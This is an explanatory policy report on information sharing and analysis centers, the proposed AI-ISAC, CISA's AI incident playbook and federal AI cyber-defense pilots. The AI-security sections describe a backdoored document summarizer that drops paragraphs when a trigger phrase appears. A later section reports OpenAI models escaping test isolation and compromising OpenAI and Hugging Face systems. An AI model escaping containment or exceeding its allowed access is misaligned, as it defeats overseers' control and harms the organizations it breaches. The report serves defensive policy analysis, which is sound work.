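# A government-led AI information sharing and analysis center for cyber defense

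## What is an information sharing and analysis center?

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body through which organizations, usually in the same industry, share warnings about threats and advice on defense. Banks, power companies and software makers in the United States each have one. Most ISACs are nonprofit corporations, and 25 of them belonged to their national council, according to an older brochure from IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology industry. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an "AI-ISAC", a center for AI security threats under the Department of Homeland Security. Much of the argument about that proposal is about what the existing centers do and who controls them.

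### Why one victim's knowledge helps the next target

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. When the maker of a product learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, a corrected version that every customer has to install. Many customers wait months to install it and stay open to attack until they do, so it matters who learns of a flaw first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately so that a patch exists before the flaw becomes public.

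Threat intelligence is knowledge about which groups of attackers are active, whom they target, what tools they use and what traces they leave. Security staff call these traces "indicators of compromise". Typical examples are the internet address of a server that collects stolen data and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

Attackers reuse their work because preparing a new attack for each target would cost too much. A criminal group that has rented servers, written malicious software and composed a convincing email will try the same package on many banks. The first bank to notice can give the others the servers' addresses, and they can block them before the email arrives. This protects the other banks with little effort on their part. The bank that shares gets no immediate benefit and takes a risk, since customers, competitors, regulators or a plaintiff's lawyer may find out that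 somebody got into its network. Most of the rules in the centers' documents make sense as attempts to reduce that risk.

### Where the centers came from

President Clinton began the process of creating these centers in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which dealt with critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm the country. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the Clinton Administration (1998) said in its public paper on the directive that it would avoid new regulation where feasible and preferred voluntary participation. Each industry got a federal department as its contact: Treasury for banking, Energy for electric power, and Commerce for information and communications. The directive also ordered a White House coordinator to "strongly encourage the creation of a private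 sector information sharing and analysis center".

Industry would decide the new center's design, but the administration suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal agency that gathers reports of disease and sends back statistics and advice. Under that model, the center would keep baseline figures on attacks, pass information between industries and hold a library of past incidents. It would have no regulatory or police role.

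The same directive also set up a government-run center, the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, which combined warnings with criminal investigation. Every federal agency had to send it what the agency knew about threats and attacks. A Hoover Institution essay describes it as "a kind of super-ISAC run by the government". The United States therefore tried both industry-run and government-run centers from the start. The FBI's center stopped being a separate body in 2003, when the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed most of it, while industry-run centers multiplied. That is weak evidence about which design works better, because the reorganization after September 11 moved many offices regardless of how they had performed.

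The 1998 paper describes a single private center for all industries, but companies built one per industry. The finance center, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. It now says that PDD-63 asked each sector to create its own organization, which matches what happened but not the paper's text. The electricity center also opened in 1999, and IT-ISAC was founded in 2000 and began operating in 2001. Although the directive also covered physical attacks and natural disasters, officials concentrated on hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*. The centers began covering physical threats after September 11.

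An industry-by-industry system leaves out companies that fit no obvious industry and groups that share a region or a type of customer. President Obama therefore issued Executive Order 13691 in February 2015, which told the Department of Homeland Security to encourage "information sharing and analysis organizations" (ISAOs), which can form around any shared interest. The two categories overlap. The ISAO Standards Organization, which supports the newer groups, also lists the finance center in its directory. An AI-ISAC would arguably be closer to an ISAO despite its name, since nearly every industry now uses AI.

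### Who pays, who joins and who decides

FS-ISAC sorts firms into seven tiers by assets, revenue or assets under management, and a firm's tier determines its dues and much of the service it receives. Firms in the lowest tier get four user accounts on the alert system, those in the second-highest get a hundred, and those in the top tier have no limit. Firms in the three lowest tiers pay extra for the automated feed of indicators that security software can read directly, and those in the lowest tier cannot join the twice-monthly threat calls. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, US institutions with less than $1 billion in assets can also choose to receive only critical notices, without access to the members' platforms.

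The *Membership Agreement* of IT-ISAC, the technology center, offers three levels at $3,000, $8,000 and $25,000 a year. The applicant picks one, subject to the board's approval.

Electricity companies fund their center, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), indirectly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) operates E-ISAC and funds it mainly from its own budget, which relies on charges to the industry. NERC's board, rather than the center's members, votes on that budget. For 2026, the board approved a 4.3% larger budget and a 4.9% increase in the charges. The American Public Power Association reported that the board first consulted a committee of E-ISAC members, among others.

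At the other two centers, the members that pay the most govern. FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors* page lists 17 global directors, 16 from member firms, including JPMorganChase, Citi and Bank of America, and one from FS-ISAC itself. The members elect them. IT-ISAC draws its board from members at the $25,000 level, which include IBM, Intel and AT&T. The older brochure showed two guaranteed board seats at that level and none at the lower levels. A software company that pays $3,000 can therefore use the service without having much say in how it runs.

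Government has no seat on the board of either IT-ISAC or FS-ISAC. IT-ISAC admits only private organizations. FS-ISAC bars financial regulators from its channels, with a narrow exception for authorized staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their agency's own systems. This is probably because banks don't want their examiners to read what they tell their peers about a break-in.

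E-ISAC is the awkward case because its parent, NERC, writes the reliability standards for the North American grid and penalizes companies that break them. A code of conduct protects what members share and separates the center from enforcement, according to E-ISAC (2026), and members can post to the center's portal anonymously. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, urged power companies to sign up (*RF encourages registered entities to join the E-ISAC*). By January 2024 the center had about 1,800 members and partners, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024). A center can evidently attract members while belonging to an enforcer, but the membership count doesn't show how candid those members are.

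The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, relied on federal funding for years but has lost it and now charges fees. Meanwhile, some large companies have begun to organize outside the ISACs. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the founders of an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, linked the move to a loss of faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help. JPMorgan and AT&T also hold leadership positions in the finance and technology ISACs, so they are now investing in both the alliance and the existing centers.

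The daily work consists of analyzing threats and hosting discussions among members. Staff at IT-ISAC write daily threat reports, maintain more than 250 profiles of attackers' methods and keep a tracker with over 10,000 ransomware incidents (attacks in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment). FS-ISAC's analysts publish alerts and longer reports, while committees of members set a "cyber threat level" for each world region. Both centers also run discussion groups, which need rules because the participants compete with each other. FS-ISAC forbids members to discuss prices or company plans, and nobody may use its forums to recommend for or against a supplier's product.

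FS-ISAC deals with government through a few defined channels. It keeps two liaisons at the operations center of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency inside the Department of Homeland Security, and two more with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The liaisons pass official warnings to FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC shares a company's information with government partners only with that company's explicit permission.

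### How one warning travels

Suppose the security staff of a mid-sized bank find that several employees have received a fake invoice by email, with an attachment that connects to an unfamiliar server. They record the sender's domain, the server's address, the file's fingerprint and a short description of how the trick worked. They leave out the bank's name and anything else that would identify it. IT-ISAC's contract requires the member to make reasonable efforts to remove identifying details, and the center's staff to then do the same.

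Next they choose a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that show how widely information may be shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. The current version, from August 2022, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The middle column below follows FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the right-hand column follows the chapter on ISACs in CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

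| Label | Who may receive it from the recipient | Inside an ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody. In a meeting, it stays with the people present | No onward sharing |
| AMBER+STRICT | Only people in the recipient's own organization | The center's management needs the sender's permission before passing it to members |
| AMBER | People in the organization and its clients who need to know | Management may pass it to members if the sender addressed it to the group; one member may not pass it to another |
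| GREEN | The wider community, but never through public channels | Any member may pass it to any other |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Anyone |

The bank marks its report AMBER and enters it in Share, FS-ISAC's alert system. Software confirms that the sender is a real member, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. An analyst may then assess the submission and write it up. The alert describes the threat and its severity and includes advice on what to do. It names no company unless the bank has agreed to that. It goes to preset groups, which can depend on region, interest or membership tier. Someone at a second bank then searches its network records for the server's address. If the address appears there, the second bank has found an intrusion it had missed. If not, its staff block the address.

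Staff at the second bank may show the alert to colleagues who need it and to a security contractor with a confidentiality agreement, but they may not forward it to a friend at a power company. CISA gets it only if the first bank agrees.

Organizations define the labels differently. FS-ISAC lets a company share AMBER information with its security contractors. CISA's guide tells companies to ask the sender before doing so, but lets them share the information with their clients. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* also still uses WHITE, the old name for CLEAR. Defaults for unmarked submissions differ too. FS-ISAC treats them as AMBER, while IT-ISAC treats them as anonymous but non-confidential, so it hides who sent them but may let the content go anywhere. The sharing rules for a report can therefore change when it moves from one system to another, and a center that hoped to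 connect industries would have to resolve these differences early.

The labels also have no legal force of their own. The White House, in *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), said that the US government would "continue to lead in the use of TLP", but the protocol is a convention and does not override freedom of information laws or other legal duties to disclose. The 2015 law on cyber information sharing provides protection against those. Between members, contracts give the labels force. FS-ISAC writes the labels into its rules and holds members to them even after they leave. IT-ISAC's contract limits its claim against a member that breaches confidentiality to twice that member's annual dues, or $6,000 for a company at the lowest level. That sum is too small to deter a large firm. As far as one can tell from the documents, members keep information confidential because others would soon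 stop sharing with a company known for leaking.

### What AI changes

AI adds two things to this picture. The first is a new kind of target. Attackers can steal an AI model, corrupt the data it learns from, or feed it text that makes it ignore its instructions. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) asks companies to report such incidents. It is a voluntary guide for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's forum for working with industry. Its checklist includes familiar items, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, and some new ones: the model's name and version, what is known of its training data, the outside systems it could reach, and the hostile prompt with the model's answer. CISA's staff then validate, anonymize and redistribute the material under the same traffic-light labels.

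Existing sharing systems can handle all of this fairly well. An ISAC can circulate a hostile prompt as text, though the prompt will probably become outdated faster than a server address because an attacker can reword it in seconds. Some information is too dangerous to share even among trusted partners. Under the playbook, companies that hold a non-public demonstration of how to exploit a flaw should keep it out of the ordinary exchange and send it to CISA through a separate form for vulnerabilities.

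The other addition is speed, because AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks, so reports reached a software maker at a rate its engineers could more or less handle. A model can produce a long list of possible flaws in an afternoon. Somebody still has to check that each one is real, write the patch and make sure it breaks nothing else, and then thousands of customers have to install it. More alerts do not help much at that point, because the people who receive them are already behind.

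Defenders would gain more from using such a model on their own systems before attackers have anything as good. An ISAC is not a good guide to arranging that access, because an ordinary ISAC shares information, and one member can read an alert without taking anything from the others. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, belongs to a developer that pays to run it and can withdraw access. Users who get access early have a head start over those who wait. The model also works on any target, so a user who can search a hospital's network for vulnerabilities to fix can also search it for vulnerabilities to exploit. Deciding who may use such a model therefore means choosing between applicants, monitoring what they do with it and cutting some of them off.

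The centers' documents barely cover that task. IT-ISAC promises to give information to all members "on a non-discriminatory basis", whatever dues they pay. The promise excludes material that a member submits only for trend analysis, and laws and government orders override it. The center may also withhold or delay an item from particular members if it judges that disclosure could cause substantial harm to people, property or the technology infrastructure, and it accepts no liability for how it uses that discretion. Nearly every request for a model that can break into networks would raise the risk of such harm, which will hardly ever matter for a bulletin about a fake invoice.

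## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan propose, and does AI need its own center?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a 28-page set of recommendations for federal agencies released in July 2025, included a proposal for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber policy at the White House, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The center's purpose, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, was to "promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the critical infrastructure sectors. It would share information, as the industry centers do, but the proposal did not give it any role in deciding who may use powerful models.

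The administration reasoned that AI would help infrastructure operators defend themselves but would also give attackers a new target. A bank that relies on a model to spot intrusions may miss them if somebody tampers with the model. The Plan therefore calls for AI in safety-critical and homeland security work to raise an alarm at signs of "data poisoning or adversarial example attacks", as CyberScoop reported. In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often in ways a person would overlook, so that the model misreads it.

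In July 2025, Cybersecurity Dive summarized two companion recommendations on the same threats. The department would write guidance for companies on fixing flaws in AI systems and countering hackers who use AI, and federal agencies would pass on what they know about AI vulnerabilities.

The Plan's section on incident response assigns some of this work again. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints that section with comments. The section has the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly lead an effort to encourage "responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information", with four White House offices coordinating. It is unclear whether that information would go through the AI-ISAC.

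### What the proposal left open

The biggest gap is who would belong to the center. Sharing across infrastructure sectors suggests a center for the thousands of banks, utilities and hospitals that use AI. But in February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive described a center for the AI industry, whose members would probably share information about threats and brief the government so that agencies could warn everyone else. A center for everyone who uses AI would be about as broad as all the existing ISACs together, while one for the companies that build the leading models would have only a few members.

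The term "AI-security threat information" is also vague. It could mean information about attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model, or about attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as sending machine-written scam emails. Press coverage assumed it meant both. Much of the later disagreement comes from people discussing one meaning when the other was at issue.

The proposal doesn't specify a budget or dues. Companies would probably ask about funding early, since MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, lost federal money it had relied on for years. The proposal also doesn't specify the center's legal form, which could be an office inside the department, a nonprofit working under a federal contract, or a membership corporation with officials on its board. The legal form affects who can demand to see the center's records and whether members elect its leaders.

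Whatever its details, the proposed AI center would be the first ISAC organized around a technology rather than an industry or a type of government. A federal department would lead it, whereas industry designed most of the existing centers for itself. The closest precedent for federal leadership is the FBI's old infrastructure protection center, which is not encouraging for companies that worry about telling an investigator what went wrong.

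### The playbook that came first

CISA already had a way to collect reports of AI incidents when the Plan came out. It had published its voluntary AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, six months before the Plan and just before the change of administration.

Suppose someone types a cleverly worded request into a utility's customer service model, and the model begins revealing other customers' addresses. Under the playbook, the utility would send CISA the request, the model's answer, and the other details on the checklist, and CISA would pass an anonymized version to other companies.

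The playbook already covers most of what the AI-ISAC would do with a report. But it does not provide a standing membership, so AI developers have no fixed group in which they know each other and expect to hear from each other. ISACs rely heavily on that familiarity, because companies are more candid with people they meet regularly. The case for the AI-ISAC therefore has to rest on its membership and the analysis its staff could do, because the federal government already had a place to send reports before anyone proposed the center.

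### From draft memo to task force

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that the plan for the AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He was speaking at a conference of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. He said there were "a couple of different options" and no timeline. His main concern was finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. The question of who would lead the center was apparently open again, six months after the AI Action Plan had put the Department of Homeland Security in charge.

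Reporters at the event gave different accounts of Andersen's concern. Cybersecurity Dive reported a worry that industry, if it disliked the government's center, would later set up "a separate, parallel group". CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel, AI information sharing* instead described a concern that a government body would run parallel to what industry already does. Nextgov's account is closer to CyberScoop's, with Andersen saying the government did not want to copy an existing private effort. The two concerns are compatible, but they call for different precautions. An official worried about companies leaving would try to offer them something they cannot get alone, such as government intelligence, while one worried about duplication would first ask whether to build the center at all.

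As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC does not appear to exist. No agency seems to have announced a launch, and the February remarks remain the latest official statement about it. Other bodies have taken up parts of its proposed work or may do so.

The Treasury-managed Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which opened in July, collects vulnerabilities that AI tools discover. The Department of Homeland Security has also moved to replace the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for government and industry that it disbanded in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Andersen said in February that the replacement could hold working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables and industrial control systems. A group on AI would fit that design, though Andersen did not propose one.

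A bipartisan bill in Congress would give some of the work to the Commerce Department by establishing a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (House Science Committee, 2026). Among other tasks, the center would support information exchange between private organizations and federal agencies to reduce AI risks. The committee advanced the bill on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction, according to *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' policy tracker. The bill doesn't call the center an ISAC, but companies that had reported a threat to the center might reasonably ask why they should report it again to Homeland Security.

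On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was absent from it. A month later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) that its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

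The task force has since begun working on issues the AI-ISAC would cover. At its first meeting it set up three subcommittees, one to coordinate with private infrastructure operators, one on incident reporting and response, and one on law enforcement. On November 12 its members discussed how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share security information. They adopted nothing, and no date for another meeting was public. Still, the AI-ISAC memo is less likely to produce a center soon, because a White House group was designing incident reporting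 for AI in November with no visible role for the agency that drafted the memo.

### Would AI-written phishing need a new center?

Security researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the AI-ISAC when the Plan came out. Software makers spent years putting features ahead of security, and one of the researchers, Shaun Ee, hoped an early start would keep AI from repeating that history, according to IAPS. That is a good argument for sharing information about AI security soon, but it does not settle whether a new organization should do the sharing.

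IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, praised the Plan's aim but opposed creating a separate center for AI. Its response to the Plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, along with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and custom-made malicious software, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for each. An ISAC is useful to its members partly because its analysts look at all the threats together and tell security teams which to deal with first. An analyst who sees only AI threats can't rank them against the rest.

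IT-ISAC added that the government could already share whatever it knows about AI threats through its working channels to the ISACs for sensitive intelligence. IT-ISAC discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, other centers also track these threats, and the National Council of ISACs connects the centers. Each center also best understands the peculiarities of its own industry.

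IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because it depends on members' dues, and a government center might offer some of the same companies a similar service for free. But the argument holds up well in an ordinary case. If a criminal had a model write the fake invoice from the previous section, the email would read better than it would have five years ago and might mention a real supplier. The bank's staff would still record the same traces, and the other banks would still block them, without anyone needing to know that a model wrote the text.

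Michael Daniel, White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, left the question more open. In CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, he said that AI-written phishing might turn out to be "still phishing". He thought policymakers could probably duplicate some existing channels for AI threats. But the new kind of attack might also prove fundamentally different, and defenders would then have to work out how to fight it and what to tell each other.

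AI could make it cheaper for attackers to replace their servers, files and emails, and the existing centers depend on attackers reusing them. If a model can prepare a new domain, file and story for every bank, the first bank's list of addresses may be useless to the second. Defenders would then need to exchange descriptions of methods that stay the same from attack to attack, such as how the criminals choose whom to impersonate. That would be a serious change for the ISACs, but not a reason to build another one, because an AI-ISAC that circulated the same addresses would have the same problem. The banks' own center is also better placed than a general one to notice a pattern in how criminals impersonate a bank's suppliers.

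So IT-ISAC's case is strong for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. But in its response, IT-ISAC calls the proposed body an ISAC for "AI-driven threats" and barely discusses attacks against AI systems, which the administration said in the Plan it was worried about.

### A poisoned model in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a software company downloads a free AI model, adapts it to summarize long documents, and sells the product to banks for loan files and to hospitals for patient records. Someone has poisoned the original model's training data so that whenever a document contains a certain odd phrase, the summary leaves out the next paragraph. A fraudster who knows the phrase can hide a debt from a loan officer, and in a hospital the same phrase could hide a patient's allergy.

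A hospital pharmacist notices the missing allergy, and the hospital reports it to the health industry's center. The staff there record the model's name and version, the phrase and the faulty summary. If the hospital's traffic-light label allows it, they send the warning through the national council to FS-ISAC, the finance industry's center, which can alert banks the same day. The existing system works up to this point, though sharing the warning across industries takes a little longer, mainly because somebody has to get permission to pass the report on.

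Ordinary software is also used across industries, and no special center exists for it. In 2021 hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that programmers had built into many products, often without documenting it. CISA, companies and volunteers worked together through existing channels to find and fix the affected software, which supports IT-ISAC's position. But the work took months, and companies spent much of that time finding out whether they had the tool at all. Companies that bought the document summarizer would face the same search, because a vendor that builds on a free model may not tell customers which one.

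The harder part of the poisoned model case is working out what the hospital has found, because models sometimes leave things out by mistake. To tell a mistake from a deliberate attack, somebody has to run the model on many documents with and without the phrase, and preferably search the training data, which usually only the developer holds. Analysts at the health center and FS-ISAC know hospitals and banks, but few are likely to have done this kind of testing, and it would be wasteful for 25 centers each to hire people who can.

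Fixing the model also differs from fixing software. When a program has a flaw, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and have a colleague check the correction. A model's behavior comes from an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, and no single line contains the fault. The administration acknowledged in the Plan that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The developer may have to retrain the model, and can then show that the known phrase no longer works, but will have a hard time showing that there isn't a second phrase.

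While the developer works on that, customers have to decide whether to keep using the product. A bank can go back to reading loan files in full and accept some delay. An emergency department may not have time for that, so it might keep the summaries and have a nurse check allergies separately. Such advice has to come from people who know hospitals, which is IT-ISAC's point about each industry's peculiarities.

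The existing centers are good at distributing the warning and telling their members how to respond, but they lack a shared team that can examine a suspicious model and contact its developer directly. CAISI already evaluates models, so its role may be the most useful part of the AI-ISAC proposal. However, a shared team could serve all the existing centers without being an ISAC itself.

### When the victim is an AI company

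AI developers are the one group without an obvious place in the existing system, since they have no ISAC of their own. An incident in July 2026 shows why that might matter. OpenAI said that during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. People around the world download AI models and data from Hugging Face. The company reported that an intrusion driven by an autonomous AI agent had reached its live systems and a limited set of internal data and login credentials, according to EconoTimes.

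At least two groups needed to know more than the public did. Other developers run similar tests and would want to know exactly how the models escaped so they could check their own isolation. OpenAI could not easily publish that in full, because the details might help someone else escape a similar test environment or break into a similar company. Organizations that download models from Hugging Face would want to know whether an intruder could have altered any of them. A bank might learn that from FS-ISAC, but only if someone had first told FS-ISAC.

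A trusted group of AI developers would help here in a way that a bulletin to banks would not. IT-ISAC could house one, since it already runs special interest groups, and AI developers could apply to join as technology companies. But it admits only private organizations, so CAISI's staff could not be members, and developers would have to meet government testers elsewhere or make a separate arrangement with them. A small center for developers, with CAISI attending and every existing ISAC receiving its warnings, would meet the need without duplicating much. It would be closer to the center for the AI industry that the press described in February 2026 than to the infrastructure-wide exchange in the Plan.

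Morgan Peirce, a CNAS researcher, argued in the think tank's commentary on the Plan that partnerships between government and companies have focused too much on sharing information and too little on planning together before an incident. Peirce wanted joint playbooks and regular exercises with AI scenarios. In the hospital example, a rehearsal would have settled who has the authority to tell hundreds of customers to switch off a product, so nobody would have to argue about it while patients waited.

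Existing centers have also begun to do more with AI than send warnings. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state, local, tribal and territorial governments would use the company's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) noted that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. The pilot is meant to test whether AI helps them, so it is too early to call it a success. But it did not require a new federal center, and it lets defenders use AI technology, which the AI-ISAC proposal never mentioned.

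### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, a report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, and to make CISA the lead agency for the sector's cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described the proposal and some doubts about it.

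Kelly and Maksimov defined the sector as the organizations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. This includes the leading models and their weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would steal), data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. They argued that an attack on any of these "could cascade across multiple sectors at once", because so many industries depend on a handful of models. They also had physical attacks in mind; Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centers within the past year.

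Maksimov preferred CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that designation marks an industry as part of something the population and the economy depend on. Designation brings federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence suited to the recipient.

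Designating AI as a sector would answer some of the questions that the Plan left open about an AI-ISAC. The center's members would be the companies in the sector's definition, and an agency would be responsible for dealing with them. Government intelligence for the sector would give those companies a reason to take part. Designation would also make the AI-ISAC more conventional, because it would serve one industry, like the centers for banks and electricity companies. The hospital with the poisoned model would still report to the health center.

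An industry does not need a designation to form an ISAC. Space companies have argued for a designation of their own, as Hayden pointed out, but they already have a working ISAC without one. Visner (2026) testified on that center's behalf before a House subcommittee in April and described a group of its members who were already defining the security problems of operations between the Earth and the Moon. AI developers could likewise found an ISAC without government action.

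Hayden expected at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but thought they could be included in an existing sector such as information technology. That would favor IT-ISAC, which could then cite federal policy to claim AI companies as part of its industry. Hayden also predicted that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments had by then taken on prominent parts of the work.

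## What did earlier government pilots of AI for cyber defense find?

The AI-ISAC in the Action Plan would have shared warnings about AI. Federal agencies had begun testing whether AI can also help defenders almost two years before the Plan. In October 2023, President Biden ordered one pilot for civilian government systems and another for national security systems. He ordered a third, for the energy sector, in January 2025. Over the same years, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran a public competition that is much better documented than any of the pilots.

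### Two pilots on government networks

The White House ordered the first two pilots in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Defense Department was responsible for national security systems and the Department of Homeland Security for the rest. Each had 180 days to plan, run and finish a project that used AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software and networks. By day 270, each also had to report to the president's national security adviser on the vulnerabilities AI had helped to find and fix.

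CISA ran the civilian pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. Lisa Einstein led it, and the agency named her its first chief AI officer around the time the results reached the White House, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*. The team wanted to know whether detection products that used AI worked better than those that did not, according to CISA's fact sheet *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. The question had practical importance because CISA already checks other agencies' networks and would have to decide whether to change its tools.

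The team narrowed the pilot to fit the deadline. It chose a task for which it could define and test accuracy, and AI that would fit into a service CISA already offered. It focused on newer kinds of product, such as those built on large language models, and considered only what was available by the end of 2023. It then tried the tools during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. In a controlled environment, testers can know which flaws are present and count the ones a tool misses. They can also see how well the tool works in a messy system by testing it on a working network.

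CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing detection tools, not replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool and might gain almost nothing from it. Some tools also behaved unpredictably, and CISA's team had trouble working out why.

CISA named no products in the fact sheet and didn't say how many vulnerabilities the tools found, missed or reported by mistake. Readers therefore can't tell whether one product did well while several others did poorly. Biden had also asked for the tools to be tested on fixing vulnerabilities, but the question CISA describes was only about detecting them.

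Even less is public about the military pilot, which DefenseScoop reported on when Biden signed the order. In April 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) credited the Defense Department with progress on its pilot. A July 26 *Fact Sheet* (2024) said both departments had reported their findings, and an October *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed both pilots among the year's accomplishments. None of these White House announcements appears to include a result from the military pilot. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of weak points in military networks. But the Pentagon could probably have published general lessons, as CISA did, without revealing those weak points.

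President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The pilots were one-time projects and both departments had reported six months earlier, so the revocation did not cut them short.

### The energy pilot that never began

Four days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which included a pilot on using AI to defend energy infrastructure. The Energy Department was to lead the pilot together with DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and private infrastructure companies could take part where appropriate (Federal Register, 2025).

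The order suggested three tasks: detecting vulnerabilities, managing patches automatically, and spotting and classifying unusual or malicious activity. The pilot could cover ordinary office systems and "operational technology", the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Automatic patching would have been the most ambitious task, because a substation controller, unlike an office computer, may not be able to restart overnight to install a patch, and a faulty patch could cut off power. But the tasks were optional, so the Energy Department could have met the order's terms with a much more modest pilot.

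The department had to launch the pilot within 180 days of the end of DARPA's competition in August 2025, which would have made the deadline early February 2026. An assessment was to follow when the pilot was complete.

On June 6, 2025, Trump replaced the whole section on AI through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). The table compares the two versions.

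| Biden's order, January 2025 | After Trump's amendment, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy pilot, within 180 days of the end of DARPA's competition | Deleted |
| Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense, within 270 days | Deleted |
| Priority funding for new datasets for cyber defense research, and wider access to existing ones, within 150 days | Only the access remains, due by November 1, 2025 |
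| Priority for research on four topics, including the security of AI-written code | Deleted |
| Agencies to include AI vulnerabilities in their normal procedures for handling flaws, within 150 days | Kept, due by November 1, 2025, with White House offices coordinating |

The competition still had two months to run when Trump signed the amendment, so the 180 days never started and no energy pilot took place under the order. Trump gave no reason for dropping the pilot. He kept the provision on AI vulnerabilities, which also requires agencies to share indicators of compromise for AI systems. That provision is the closest part of the order to the AI-ISAC, which the administration proposed a month later, but it covers agencies' own procedures and does not create a place for companies to exchange warnings.

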